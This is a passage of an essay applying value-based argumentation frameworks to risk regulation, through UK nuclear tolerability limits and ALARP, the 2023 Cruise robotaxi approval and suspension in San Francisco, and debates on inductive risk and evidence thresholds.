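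The councillor passes the test if each argument has its own value, but fails it with the original labels. Under those labels, the councillor ranks infrastructure above the economy by dropping F's attack on E, and the environment above infrastructure by dropping D's attack on A. The environment must therefore rank above the economy, so F should not defeat G either, but the councillor says it does. This may be because the councillor expects charging stations to pay for themselves, which would be a disagreement about facts.

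A set of reports can also fail even when no labels are fixed. Suppose one person says that F defeats G, another says that G defeats F, and a third says that neither defeats the other. The third person would have to rank each argument's value above the other's, which is impossible. Airiau and colleagues suggest that an online debating platform could detect this and ask the third person whether the two arguments conflict at all.

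Failing the test means the model's values and rankings cannot explain the disagreement by themselves. The parties may attach different values to the same argument, interpret it differently or disagree about the facts. Passing is much weaker evidence, because in the lenient version anyone who drops only one attack passes, whatever their reason. A developer who ignores a privacy objection out of self-interest would look the same as one who sincerely ranks privacy low.

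Fixing the labels catches some of these cases, because no ranking can block an attack between arguments with the same value. In Hal's case, both claims about Carla's supply of insulin are labelled "fact". Someone who says that G defeats H but not the reverse has taken a side on the facts, and fails the test.

A computer can check the three conditions quickly, with or without fixed labels. Adding a limit on the number of values makes the problem NP-complete, provided that the limit is at least three and people may know different arguments. Such a limit is useful because giving 20 arguments 20 different values explains very little.

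The proof uses the problem of colouring the points in a diagram so that no two linked points have the same colour. Airiau and colleagues turn each point into an argument and each link into an attack. For every pair of arguments, they add a person who knows only those two and reports no successful attack between them. If the two are linked, that person must rank one argument's value above the other's, so the arguments need different values. Any assignment of values that explains all the reports is therefore a valid colouring. The test is fast again if there are at most two values and everyone knows the same arguments, but Airiau and colleagues left open whether it is fast when only one of those conditions holds.

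They suggest using the test to analyse past decisions, such as one about a hydroelectric project in Québec. Jean Tremblay and Irène Abi-Zeid had reconstructed that debate as 20 arguments with seven values. They compared 18 versions of the framework with the committee's actual decision, but had to use their own judgement to choose the versions. The test could help by ruling out versions that no set of rankings can explain.

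### How much agreement is enough?

A panel may not need a combined ranking if its members agree enough to go ahead without one. *Disagree and Commit* (Kampik and Nieves, 2025) proposes ways to measure that agreement. The title comes from a management practice in which people debate a decision and then carry it out even if they still disagree.

Their example has four arguments, each with its own value. Arguments *a* and *b* attack each other, *c* attacks *b*, and *d* attacks *c*. Three people each have a single preference between values. A person's satisfaction with a proposed set is the proportion of the four arguments on which the set matches what that person accepts and rejects. The table shows each person's satisfaction with the set {*a*, *d*}.

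| Person | Prefers the value of | Accepts | Satisfaction with {*a*, *d*} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* to *b* | *a*, *d* | 1 |
| 2 | *b* to *a* | *b*, *d* | 1/2 |
| 3 | *c* to *d* | *a*, *c*, *d* | 3/4 |

The minimum agreement is the highest satisfaction that a single set can guarantee to everyone, which here is one half. No set can do better, because Persons 2 and 3 disagree about three arguments, so any set must differ from one of them on at least two. The mean agreement is the highest average satisfaction that any set can achieve. Here it is three quarters, which {*a*, *d*} also achieves.

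With three people and four arguments, one half is the lowest minimum satisfaction that the best set can have. There are 16 possible sets, and each person's satisfaction is below one half for only five of them. Three people can therefore rule out at most 15, which leaves at least one set that gives everyone one half or more.

Kampik and Nieves say that one half is the lowest possible minimum satisfaction for four arguments, however many people there are, but this is wrong. Suppose one person accepts all four arguments, a second accepts only *a*, *b* and *c*, a third accepts only *d*, and a fourth accepts none. Every compromise then leaves someone with a satisfaction of one quarter or less.

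Kampik and Nieves also measure how much a value contributes to disagreement by deleting every preference that mentions it and recalculating the agreement. The arguments and attacks stay the same. Doing this for the value of *b* raises the minimum agreement from one half to three quarters and the mean from three quarters to eleven twelfths.

Part of this increase comes from indecision. Persons 1 and 2 no longer have any preferences, so {*a*, *d*} and {*b*, *d*} are both preferred extensions for each of them. The measure uses whichever extension is closer to the proposed set, so Person 2 now counts as fully satisfied with {*a*, *d*} without having gained any reason to favour *a*.

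Kampik and Nieves tested their measures on randomly generated debates among three simulated agents. Removing one value typically changed agreement by at most a tenth of the largest possible change. When they added arguments to a debate, the median agreement changed least and the minimum changed most. A group that goes ahead because most members are satisfied could therefore lose the support of its least satisfied member when new arguments appear.

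Averages from random debates are a poor guide to a particular one. In the diesel debate, Experts 1 and 3 disagree about all seven arguments, and the panel's minimum agreement is three sevenths. Removing the economy from the experts' rankings raises that minimum to 1. F and G then defeat each other for all three experts, so each expert can accept A, C, E and G. But Experts 1 and 3 could equally well accept B, D and F and reject the ban. This scores as complete agreement even though two of the three experts have not decided whether to ban diesel cars.

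## Sizewell B: public limits on nuclear risk

The three experts on diesel cars ranked the environment against the economy without saying how much money cleaner air was worth. Britain's nuclear regulator must state amounts, so it publishes the chance of death it will tolerate for workers and for people living near a reactor. It also expects operators to weigh the cost of each further precaution against the risk it would remove.

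The practice began with Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor that the state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board wanted to build on the Suffolk coast. Frank Layfield, a planning lawyer, held a public inquiry into the plan from January 1983 to March 1985. In *Sizewell B Public Inquiry* (1987), Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, which then licensed nuclear sites, publish guidelines on the levels of risk it considered tolerable. He wanted public opinion to "underlie the evaluation of risk" and thought people had too little information to understand how nuclear regulation worked.

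Until then, regulators had mostly left the subject to experts. Many experts doubted that the public could follow the numbers, and some said that discussing them only stirred up objections. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, replied to Layfield with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, published on 4 February 1988 (Hansard, 1988). It revised the document in 1992, after public comments and a second inquiry, led by Michael Barnes, into a reactor at Hinkley Point.

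### The limits

The Health and Safety Executive distinguished tolerating a risk, which means living with it for some benefit while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible, from accepting it, which means taking it more or less as it is. It attached numbers to both ideas, expressed as chances per year, like the sample limit that Buhl and colleagues wrote for AI.

| Chance of death per year | What it marks | Similar risk |
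|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should face | Coalface mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should face from one large industrial plant | Dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | The benchmark for members of the public near a new nuclear station | An accident at work in the safest industries |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | The level that is "broadly acceptable" | Electrocution at home |

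The regulator based the workers' limit on the risks that large groups of workers already ran. Workers put up with those risks, but a miner with few other jobs to choose from may not have thought them reasonable. The limit for the public is ten times stricter because neighbours of a plant, unlike its workers, have no choice about their exposure, and some of them are especially vulnerable.

Barnes had wanted a public limit of 1 in 100,000 at Hinkley Point. The regulator kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for all industries and adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because engineers could broadly achieve it.

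Assessors estimate such small chances by multiplying larger ones. In the regulator's simplified example, the pumps that supply a reactor's boilers fail once in 100 years, and the shutdown system fails once in 100,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10 million per year. Assessors then look for anything that could cause both at once, such as a power cut.

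Limits on risk to individuals do not cover some of the harms people fear from a disaster, such as loss of land and disruption to a whole region. The regulator considered adding up these harms and multiplying the total by its probability, but found no agreed way of valuing them. In 1988 it suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years, across a whole programme of reactors, would be just tolerable. By 1992 it had decided that nobody could set a sensible limit for a programme of unknown size and design, and it turned to limits for each plant.

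The regulator also compared reactors with Canvey Island, a petrochemical complex on the Thames. After safety improvements, the estimated chance of an accident there with more than 1,500 casualties was 1 in 5,000 per year. The regulator calculated that 20 to 50 modern reactors together would have about the same chance of killing hundreds of people as the installations at Canvey.

### As low as reasonably practicable

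Even when risks are within the limits, British law requires employers to make them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The leading case on what this means is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner died when the unsupported side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Board argued that shoring up all its roadways would cost too much, but the Court of Appeal found for the miner's widow. Lord Justice Asquith said that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

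The Health and Safety Executive combined this duty with its limits to make three zones. Above the upper limit, an operator must reduce the risk even if the cost puts it out of business. Below the broadly acceptable level, the regulator will not ask for further improvements that cost money. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, and must spend proportionately more when the risk is close to the upper limit.

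To weigh a precaution's benefit against its cost, the regulator needs a monetary value for preventing a death. Economists estimate this from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. This figure values a small reduction in risk for many people rather than the life of a particular person, because nobody knows who would have died.

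Suppose a backup cooling system costs £5 million and would prevent one expected death over the life of a plant. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, the cost is two and a half times the benefit. The operator must install the system unless that ratio counts as grossly disproportionate.

| Cost may exceed benefit by a factor of | Most the operator must spend | Is the £5 million system required? |
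|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2 million | No |
| 2 | £4 million | No |
| 3 | £6 million | Yes |
| 10 | £20 million | Yes |

The courts have never fixed the factor, and in 1992 neither the regulator nor the industry wanted them to. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, from a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton, reports that in current practice the factor is 10 for a proposed plant at the upper level in the regulator's guidance and 1 for a plant at the lower level. The same £5 million system would therefore be compulsory at the first plant and optional at the second.

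The value placed on preventing a death matters just as much. In 1992 the Department of Transport valued preventing a road death at £660,000, and the Health and Safety Executive treated that figure as a minimum for other risks. At that value the cooling system costs more than seven times its benefit, so it would no longer be required under a factor of 3.

### What a bare ranking leaves out

In a value-based framework, this decision needs two arguments. The first, "Install the system, because it would prevent a death", promotes the value "life". The second, "Do not install it, because it costs £5 million", promotes the value "money" and attacks the first.

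The system's price cannot change an audience's verdict, because it does not change the value each argument promotes. An audience that ranks life above money requires the system even at £5 billion, while one that ranks money above life, or has no preference between them, rejects it even at £5.

A regulator who uses a factor of 3 would require the system at £5 million but not at £7 million. Requiring it at £5 million implies that the regulator ranks life above money, but rejecting it at £7 million because of the cost implies that the regulator does not. No ranking of these two values would therefore explain both decisions under the test that Airiau and colleagues devised, even though anyone who knew the factor could predict them.

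A ranking of values works better when the risk is very high or very low. Above the upper limit, the regulator behaves like an audience that puts life first, and below the broadly acceptable level it behaves like one that puts money first. But most arguments between operators and regulators concern the middle zone, where the decision depends on how much risk and how much money are involved.

The modeller can account for amounts by using separate arguments, with separate values, for large and small effects. With a factor of 3 and one expected death at stake, the modeller could label any cost above £6 million "excessive cost" and any smaller one "modest cost". An audience that ranks excessive cost first, life second and modest cost last then reaches the same verdicts as the regulator.

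Benefits need grades too, because a precaution that prevents only a hundredth of an expected death justifies spending £60,000, so £5 million would be excessive. The modeller could place every cost and benefit on one scale, with each cost at its own amount and each benefit at its money value times the factor. Preventing a death would be placed at £20 million for a plant near the upper level and £2 million for one near the lower level, with the £5 million cost between them. The resulting ranking reproduces the regulator's verdict on each precaution, but only because somebody has already done the arithmetic. Anyone who thinks that a factor of 10 is too high would find only its effects on a long list of grades, because the framework does not contain the factor itself.

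Splitting the values this way also prevents costs from being added together, because each attack succeeds or fails separately. Suppose the system costs £4 million to build, and the operator loses another £4 million of electricity sales while fitting it. Each cost is too modest for its attack to succeed, so the audience requires the system even though the total cost of £8 million is excessive. To avoid this, the modeller has to notice that the two costs belong together and combine them in one argument.

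### Arguments with several values

A backup pump may protect the neighbours and also keep the power station running. A framework that gives each argument a single value can represent only one of these benefits. Kaci and van der Torre (2007) remove this restriction in *Preference-based argumentation* by replacing the function *val*, which maps each argument to one value, with a function *arg*, which maps each value to the set of arguments that promote it. The argument for the pump can then belong to the sets for both life and reliability, and an argument can also promote no value.

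Preferring life to money now means comparing two sets of arguments, and Kaci and van der Torre distinguish three things it could mean:

- Every argument for life outranks every argument for money. This is Bench-Capon's meaning.
- At least one argument for life outranks every argument for money.
- Every argument for life outranks at least one argument for money.

The second meaning allows a regulator to put life first without having to spend whatever it takes to protect it. Suppose the alternative to the £5 million cooling system is a thicker wall that also costs £5 million but would prevent only a thousandth of an expected death. Each faces an objection to its cost. If the argument for the cooling system outranks both objections, the audience prefers life to money in this sense, even if the argument for the wall ranks below them.

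That preference alone is not enough to reject the wall, because the matching algorithm places each argument as high as the stated preferences allow, and both safety arguments still rank above both objections. The modeller has to add that the objection to the wall outranks the argument for it. The algorithm then ranks the cooling system first, the two objections next and the wall last, which gives the verdict the regulator wants. Under Bench-Capon's meaning, the two preferences would contradict each other.

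This is more flexible than a bare ranking, but the model still only records the exception for the wall. It provides no way to derive the need for an exception from £5 million and a thousandth of a death. It also does not add up the benefits of an argument that serves two values.

It may be better to keep the arithmetic in a factual argument, such as "the cost is two and a half times the benefit", and debate the factor separately. Modgil's extended frameworks let an argument attack an attack, so "This plant is close to the upper limit, so a cost of up to ten times the benefit is proportionate" would attack the cost objection's attack on the cooling system. An engineer could then check the ratio, and an audience that disliked the factor could challenge it directly.

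### How the public weighs risk

Counting expected deaths gives every death the same weight, but the Health and Safety Executive acknowledged that the public does not. It cited the suggestion that people tolerate the thought of electrocution at home, which killed 40 people a year, more readily than the thought of something insidious such as poisoning. Radiation is invisible, can cause cancer and can harm unborn children.

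The engineer Chauncey Starr had tried to measure such differences in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He compared the deaths per hour of exposure to various activities with the money people spent on or gained from them. He concluded that people would accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with the same benefit. He also found that the acceptable risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

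Starr assumed that the risks society already ran were ones it had found acceptable. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested this in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) by asking 76 people in Oregon, all members of the League of Women Voters or their spouses, to rate 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought that many existing risks were too high, which undermines Starr's assumption. But they did set stricter standards for involuntary risks, and also for risks that were unfamiliar, poorly understood or hard to control. They gave nuclear power extreme ratings, seeing it as involuntary, dreaded and potentially catastrophic.

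Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein compared such judgements with those of experts in *Rating the Risks* (1979). Members of the League ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while 15 risk experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with annual deaths, against 0.62 for the League members' ratings. The League members estimated that nuclear power caused fewer deaths in an average year than any other item, but they ranked it riskiest because they were thinking of a disastrous year.

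So at least part of the disagreement was not about average death tolls. It could have been factual, if the two groups expected disasters of different sizes or frequencies. It could also have been about values, if they agreed on the odds but the public minded 1,000 deaths in one accident more than 1,000 separate deaths. The rankings are consistent with both explanations, and a regulator would need to respond differently to each.

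Later researchers found weaknesses in this work. Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalysed Starr's data in 1975 and found that his results depended heavily on how he handled the figures. Lennart Sjöberg argued in 2000 that qualities such as dread and novelty explain only about a fifth of the differences between individuals' risk judgements, and appear to explain more when researchers average people's answers first. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine comparisons of experts and the public in 2001 and found little sound evidence that the two groups judge risk in systematically different ways. The studies used small samples, and their experts often differed from the public in age, sex and education as well as expertise.

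The Health and Safety Executive drew on this research when it said that preventing a death from a dreaded or involuntary risk might be worth more than £660,000, though it didn't say how much more. But it also pointed out that a fatal cancer from radiation typically shortens the victim's life by about 15 years, and a fatal accident by about 35. Two audiences that both value life could therefore disagree about radiation, because one that counts years lost would worry less about it than one that counts deaths.

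### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Fingleton's taskforce reported in November 2025 that operators and regulators had come to stress "as low as" at the expense of "reasonably practicable". Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, which Fingleton blamed partly on safety targets stricter than other countries'.

The main example is a target for the radiation dose that anyone living nearby receives from a nuclear site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which has taken over nuclear safety from the Health and Safety Executive, bases the target on the broadly acceptable risk of one in a million per year. Under the standard model of radiation harm, the chance of a fatal cancer is 5% per sievert, however small the dose. Dividing one in a million by 5% gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, a year. The average person in Britain receives 2.7 millisieverts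 a year, mostly from natural sources and medical treatment, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

Fingleton calls the target overly conservative. The comparison with everyday doses supports the claim that meeting it does little for health, but does not show that people should accept a higher dose. Someone who tolerates natural radon at home can still object to an extra dose from a power company, and the regulator observed in 1992 that people demand much lower levels of risk when others impose it on them. Scientists are also unsure how much harm very small doses do, and even if they knew, setting the target at one in a million would still be a value judgement.

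There is stronger evidence that standards have tightened without a safety reason. The regulator lowered its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, and it noted that estimates of the risk had not changed significantly. Under this approach, the industry faces stricter demands because it has performed well.

The taskforce also describes a developer who added expensive air filters to a reactor design during a British assessment. The filters reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If this means the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, the risk removed under the standard model is about 1 in 200 million per person per year. At £2 million per death prevented, removing that risk is worth a penny a year per person, or ten pence with a factor of 10. The report does not give the cost of the filters or the number of people they protected, so readers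 cannot complete the calculation, but the filters would have to protect a great many people to justify a large expense.

Fingleton recommends that the government, rather than the regulator, define which risks are tolerable, and that operators normally be allowed to stop reducing risks at the broadly acceptable level. The taskforce would also replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate, taking account of the hazard, the cost and whether a precaution would prevent a desirable activity. It found the case law inconsistent. Nail (2025) notes in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* that Britain's highest court examined the gross disproportion test in 2011. Lord Mance, one of the judges, called the phrase "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording", but lawyers disagree about whether that remark binds other courts.

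If "proportionate" meant the cost must not exceed the benefit, the £5 million cooling system would no longer be compulsory anywhere in the middle zone. But the recommendation does not set a number, so regulators and courts would still have to choose one or decide without one.

*Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government's March response, accepted the need for change but promised to define gross disproportion in law rather than abolish it. It also reversed the test, describing it as whether a precaution's benefit is grossly disproportionate to its cost. An expert panel was to define the levels of risk by June 2026, without revising the model of radiation harm or the legal dose limits. At the end of September, a think tank found that the definitions were more than 90 days late and that only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant progress, according to Wangmo's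 *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026). By then the regulators had sent ministers their own plans for faster licensing, as World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reported.

The UK government also plans to let the nuclear regulator consider climate, national security and economic growth. The regulator cannot currently count these benefits when it judges a particular precaution. Fingleton estimates that one of the reactors under construction at Hinkley Point could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. In a value-based framework, counting such benefits would add arguments against delay that are not about money, which an audience that puts life above money might accept.

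Whether those arguments succeed depends on what would replace the reactor. The taskforce took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex object that the government never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives, and that it played down safety risks. If wind farms could replace the same gas power sooner, a strict safety requirement could delay a reactor without harming the climate.

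## Robotaxis in San Francisco: how much evidence is enough?

In 2023, California's regulators had to decide how far to let Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, expand in San Francisco while evidence about the cars' safety was still coming in. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident from the failure rates of its pumps and switches, but much of the evidence about a self-driving car has to come from driving it on public roads, among people who never agreed to take part.

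### What each body counted as safety

In December 2022 Cruise asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to let it sell driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. It already sold them in parts of the city between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. By February 2023 its cars had driven a million miles with nobody at the wheel and had 36 collisions, one of which led to a reported injury. Cruise compared this record with human ride-hail driving in the city and claimed 54% fewer collisions, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

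Driverless cars kept stopping unexpectedly in the road or driving into emergency scenes. These incidents worried the city's fire, police and transport departments, but collision figures leave them out. In *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023), the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) listed 18 of them from fire department reports. In one, a firefighter had to smash a Cruise car's window to stop it at the scene of a fire.

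By August the fire department had about 50 written reports for the year, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). Some involved a rival company, Waymo. City officials said that a fire can double in size in one minute. They did not know how often the cars stopped unexpectedly, because neither company disclosed it. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, welcomed cars that never drink or speed but told regulators the cars were "not ready for prime time", KTVU reported.

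The CPUC approved the expansion on 10 August by three votes to one. In *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), it shared the city's concerns about blocked roads but asked only whether Cruise had a complete and reasonable plan for protecting passengers. It left judgments about the cars' driving ability to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had already approved the cars for the whole city. SFMTA replied that the CPUC could allow less than the DMV had approved, but not more.

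| Body | What it counted as safety | What it wanted or decided |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Fewer and milder collisions than human drivers have | Expand |
| City departments | Collisions, plus clear roads for fire engines, ambulances and buses | Expand in stages, as performance improves |
| CPUC | A reasonable plan for protecting passengers | Approve |
| DMV | How the cars behave on the road, and whether the company is truthful about it | Suspend, in October |

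Fewer crashes and faster fire engines both matter mainly because they save lives. If a modeller labels both arguments "life", no ranking of values can decide between them. An estimate of how many people each policy would kill or save could, but the companies had not released the data on their cars' stops needed to make one. According to Mission Local (2023), Genevieve Shiroma, the commissioner who voted no, wanted the companies to explain how they would keep their cars out of emergency scenes. Someone with any ranking of values could ask for that evidence.

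The disagreement over access was more clearly about values. Organisations for blind and disabled people wrote to the CPUC in support of Cruise, because a driverless car can give independence to someone who cannot drive. A person who ranks that independence above a fast emergency response could support the expansion even after accepting everything the fire department said.

### One record, two benchmarks

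The city also disputed Cruise's crash figures. SFMTA found four injury crashes in the roughly 790,000 miles that Cruise's cars drove themselves, with or without a safety driver, between June and November 2022. That is 506 per 100 million miles, which appeared to be 6.3 times the national average of 80 injuries per 100 million miles.

The CPUC rejected this analysis. It said 790,000 miles was far too few to extrapolate from, and that a national average includes quiet rural roads. It added that in three of the four crashes someone else had rear-ended the Cruise car.

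The short distance is the weaker of these objections. With only four crashes, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 140 to 1,300 crashes per 100 million miles, but even the bottom of that range is 1.7 times the national average. The choice of benchmark matters more. National statistics imply one reported collision for every 515,000 miles of driving, but Cruise and its academic partners found that ride-hail drivers in San Francisco had a collision at least every 20,000 miles, partly because the study counted minor bumps that drivers never report. Robotaxis mostly replace city driving, so a local benchmark is fairer.

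But the CPUC was less demanding about evidence in Cruise's favour. It called the company's safety record "good" and cited just five collisions, none with injuries, under Cruise's existing permit. SFMTA noted that Cruise had reported only 87,283 miles under that permit, about a ninth of the distance that the CPUC considered too short. Five collisions in 87,283 miles is about one every 17,500 miles.

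Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer who voted yes, acknowledged in a CPUC (2023) press release that "we do not yet have the data" to judge the cars against human drivers. In a safety case, the developer has the burden of proof, so missing data counts against the developer. The CPUC in effect put that burden on the city instead.

### The October collision

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

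Cruise met officials the next day. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), the company showed them a video that ended at the first stop and did not tell them the car had moved again. They learned this from another agency and received the full footage on 13 October. Cruise denied withholding anything and said it had shared the whole video (Axios, *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco*, 2023). But in 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had left the dragging out of a report to the national road-safety regulator.

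The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among the reasons that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. On the same day, General Motors' chief executive, Mary Barra, told investors that Cruise's cars had "far fewer collisions than human drivers", according to Fortune (2023). Her claim could have been true even if the cars were unsafe, because a collision count does not measure what a car does after a collision.

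People could turn against Cruise without changing how they ranked their values. Those who had supported the expansion to reduce injuries were relying on the factual claims that the cars behaved safely after a crash and that the company reported crashes fully. The dragging was evidence against the first claim, and the missing footage against the second. Neither showed whether the benefits of robotaxis outweigh the harm from delaying fire engines, so the dispute from August remained unsettled.

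### The cost of each kind of mistake

After the August vote, the City and County of San Francisco asked the CPUC to suspend its approval, arguing that the harm to the city would outweigh whatever the companies lost from a short pause. Cruise had stressed the harm of delay, citing a 2017 estimate by RAND, an American research organisation, that cars just 10% safer than the average human driver could save 600,000 American lives over 35 years. That estimate is based on such cars being in use across the country, so it is little help in judging the harm of delaying one company in one city for a few months.

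Both sides were weighing what philosophers call inductive risk, the risk of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough. We should require more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug would be much worse.

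A short calculation shows how much surer. Let *p* be the probability that a system is safe, and suppose that wrongly accepting an unsafe system is *c* times as bad as wrongly refusing a safe one. If we give a wrongful refusal a cost of 1 and correct decisions a cost of 0, the expected costs are:

- for accepting, (1 − *p*) × *c*
- for refusing, *p*

Accepting is better when (1 − *p*)*c* < *p*. Adding *pc* to both sides gives *c* < *p*(1 + *c*), so the rule is to accept when *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

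| How many times worse it is to accept wrongly (*c*) | Accept if the probability of safety is above | Verdict when it is 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | Accept |
| 19 | 0.95 | Accept |
| 99 | 0.99 | Refuse |

At a probability of 0.97, the verdict changes when *c* is about 32. Someone might well choose a higher *c* if they think a company needs a much stronger justification for endangering pedestrians, who did not choose the risk, than for endangering its own passengers.

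The value of *c* also depends on how easily a regulator can undo a mistake. The CPUC noted that it could modify, suspend or revoke the permit, which makes a mistaken approval less harmful and so lowers the threshold. But the DMV did not stop Cruise's driverless cars until 75 days after the approval, following a serious injury.

A smaller fleet reduces both the harm if the cars are unsafe and the benefit if they are safe. Limiting the number of cars therefore lowers the threshold only if the harm grows faster than the fleet, as it might if several stalled cars could block a street that one could not. Under the city's proposal for gradual expansion, regulators would also have learned more before making the larger decision, an advantage the calculation leaves out.

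### When values decide what counts as established

This complicates the rule that fact ranks above every other value, which is meant to prevent wishful thinking. The three audiences in the table agree on all the evidence and on the figure of 0.97, but two treat the system's safety as established and the third does not. None of them is thinking wishfully, because their preferences haven't changed what they believe.

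Suppose a modeller includes the argument "The cars are safe" and the objection "The evidence does not establish that", has each attack the other, and labels both "fact". Every audience then has two preferred extensions, and nothing in the framework indicates that the third audience will side with the objection. If the modeller labelled the objection "caution" instead, some audiences could override it however weak the evidence was, as with the untested shutdown system.

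A better solution is to split the claim in two. "The probability that the cars are safe is 0.97" is a factual argument, which every audience has to rank first. "That is not high enough for a risk to pedestrians" is an argument about values, which an audience may accept or reject. Under the rule, audiences still can't let wishful thinking change the estimate, but they no longer have to accept that the cars are safe.

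### Should experts report only probabilities?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a similar division of labour between people. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he replied to Rudner that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do.

In Jeffrey's example, a doctor wants to give a child polio vaccine from a batch that may contain live virus, and a vet wants to give some to a pet monkey. If giving contaminated vaccine is 99 times as bad as withholding safe vaccine for the child, but only 4 times as bad for the monkey, then a 0.97 probability that the batch is safe is high enough for the vet and too low for the doctor. Because calling the batch safe would mislead the doctor and calling it unsafe would mislead the vet, a scientist can help both by reporting the probability instead.

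Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.97 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.97, and so must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he admitted that Rudner's objection might be fatal to his own account of science. Rudner seems to conclude too much, because someone can be 97% confident of something without first accepting a hypothesis about their own confidence. But a scientist writing a report does have to decide whether to publish 0.97 or a range such as 0.90 to 0.99.

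Steele's *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* develops this point for scientists who advise governments. They have to put their findings into a form that policy makers can use, and choosing how to do so can involve value judgements. For example, an adviser whose only options are "low", "medium" and "high" may have to round a borderline risk up or down, and can reasonably consider which mistake would do more harm. The philosopher Gregor Betz has defended value-free advice by pointing to the UN's climate panel, but *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that the panel has to translate its findings too.

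In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) makes the most serious objection to Jeffrey, that scientists make value judgements long before they calculate a probability. Her main example is a 1978 Dow Chemical study in which rats received dioxin, a pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined the same liver slides three times and counted different numbers of tumours. The third time, seven experts working at the paper industry's request could not agree on how to classify the slides, so they took majority votes.

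Counting every doubtful slide as cancer will make dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while counting none of them will make it look safer and may expose the public to harm. Hiding which slides came from which rats would not have solved the problem, because the pathologists could recognise other damage in the livers of heavily dosed rats.

Cruise faced similar choices when it compared its cars with human drivers. Its staff had to judge which collisions a human driver would have reported, who had contributed most to each one, and whether anyone had faced a meaningful risk of injury. If a company settles doubtful cases in its own favour, its safety record will look better, and anyone who uses that record will calculate a higher probability that its cars are safe.

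Jeffrey's approach can accommodate some of this. The seven pathologists could have reported how they divided on each slide, and readers could then have carried that uncertainty through to the final figure. Hatchwell also defends Jeffrey in *Individual values and inductive risk*, drawing on theories of rational belief. But nobody can record every small judgement in a large study, and readers can only revisit the ones they know about. Cruise published a catalogue of its collisions, which outsiders could count again, but not of its unexpected stops, so the fire department could not calculate its own probability for the harm that worried it most.

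### How many miles are enough?

In 2016, before any company ran a large driverless service, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths happen at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the cars' death rate is below the human one, they must drive far enough without a death that cars with the human rate would have at most a 5% chance of doing the same. This requires 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars more than 12 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

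If we start by treating every possible death rate as equally likely, the confidence level here equals the probability of safety, though the two normally differ. The three audiences, with thresholds of 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99, would then need about 148, 275 and 422 million miles without a death, so Cruise's million miles could not have satisfied any of them.

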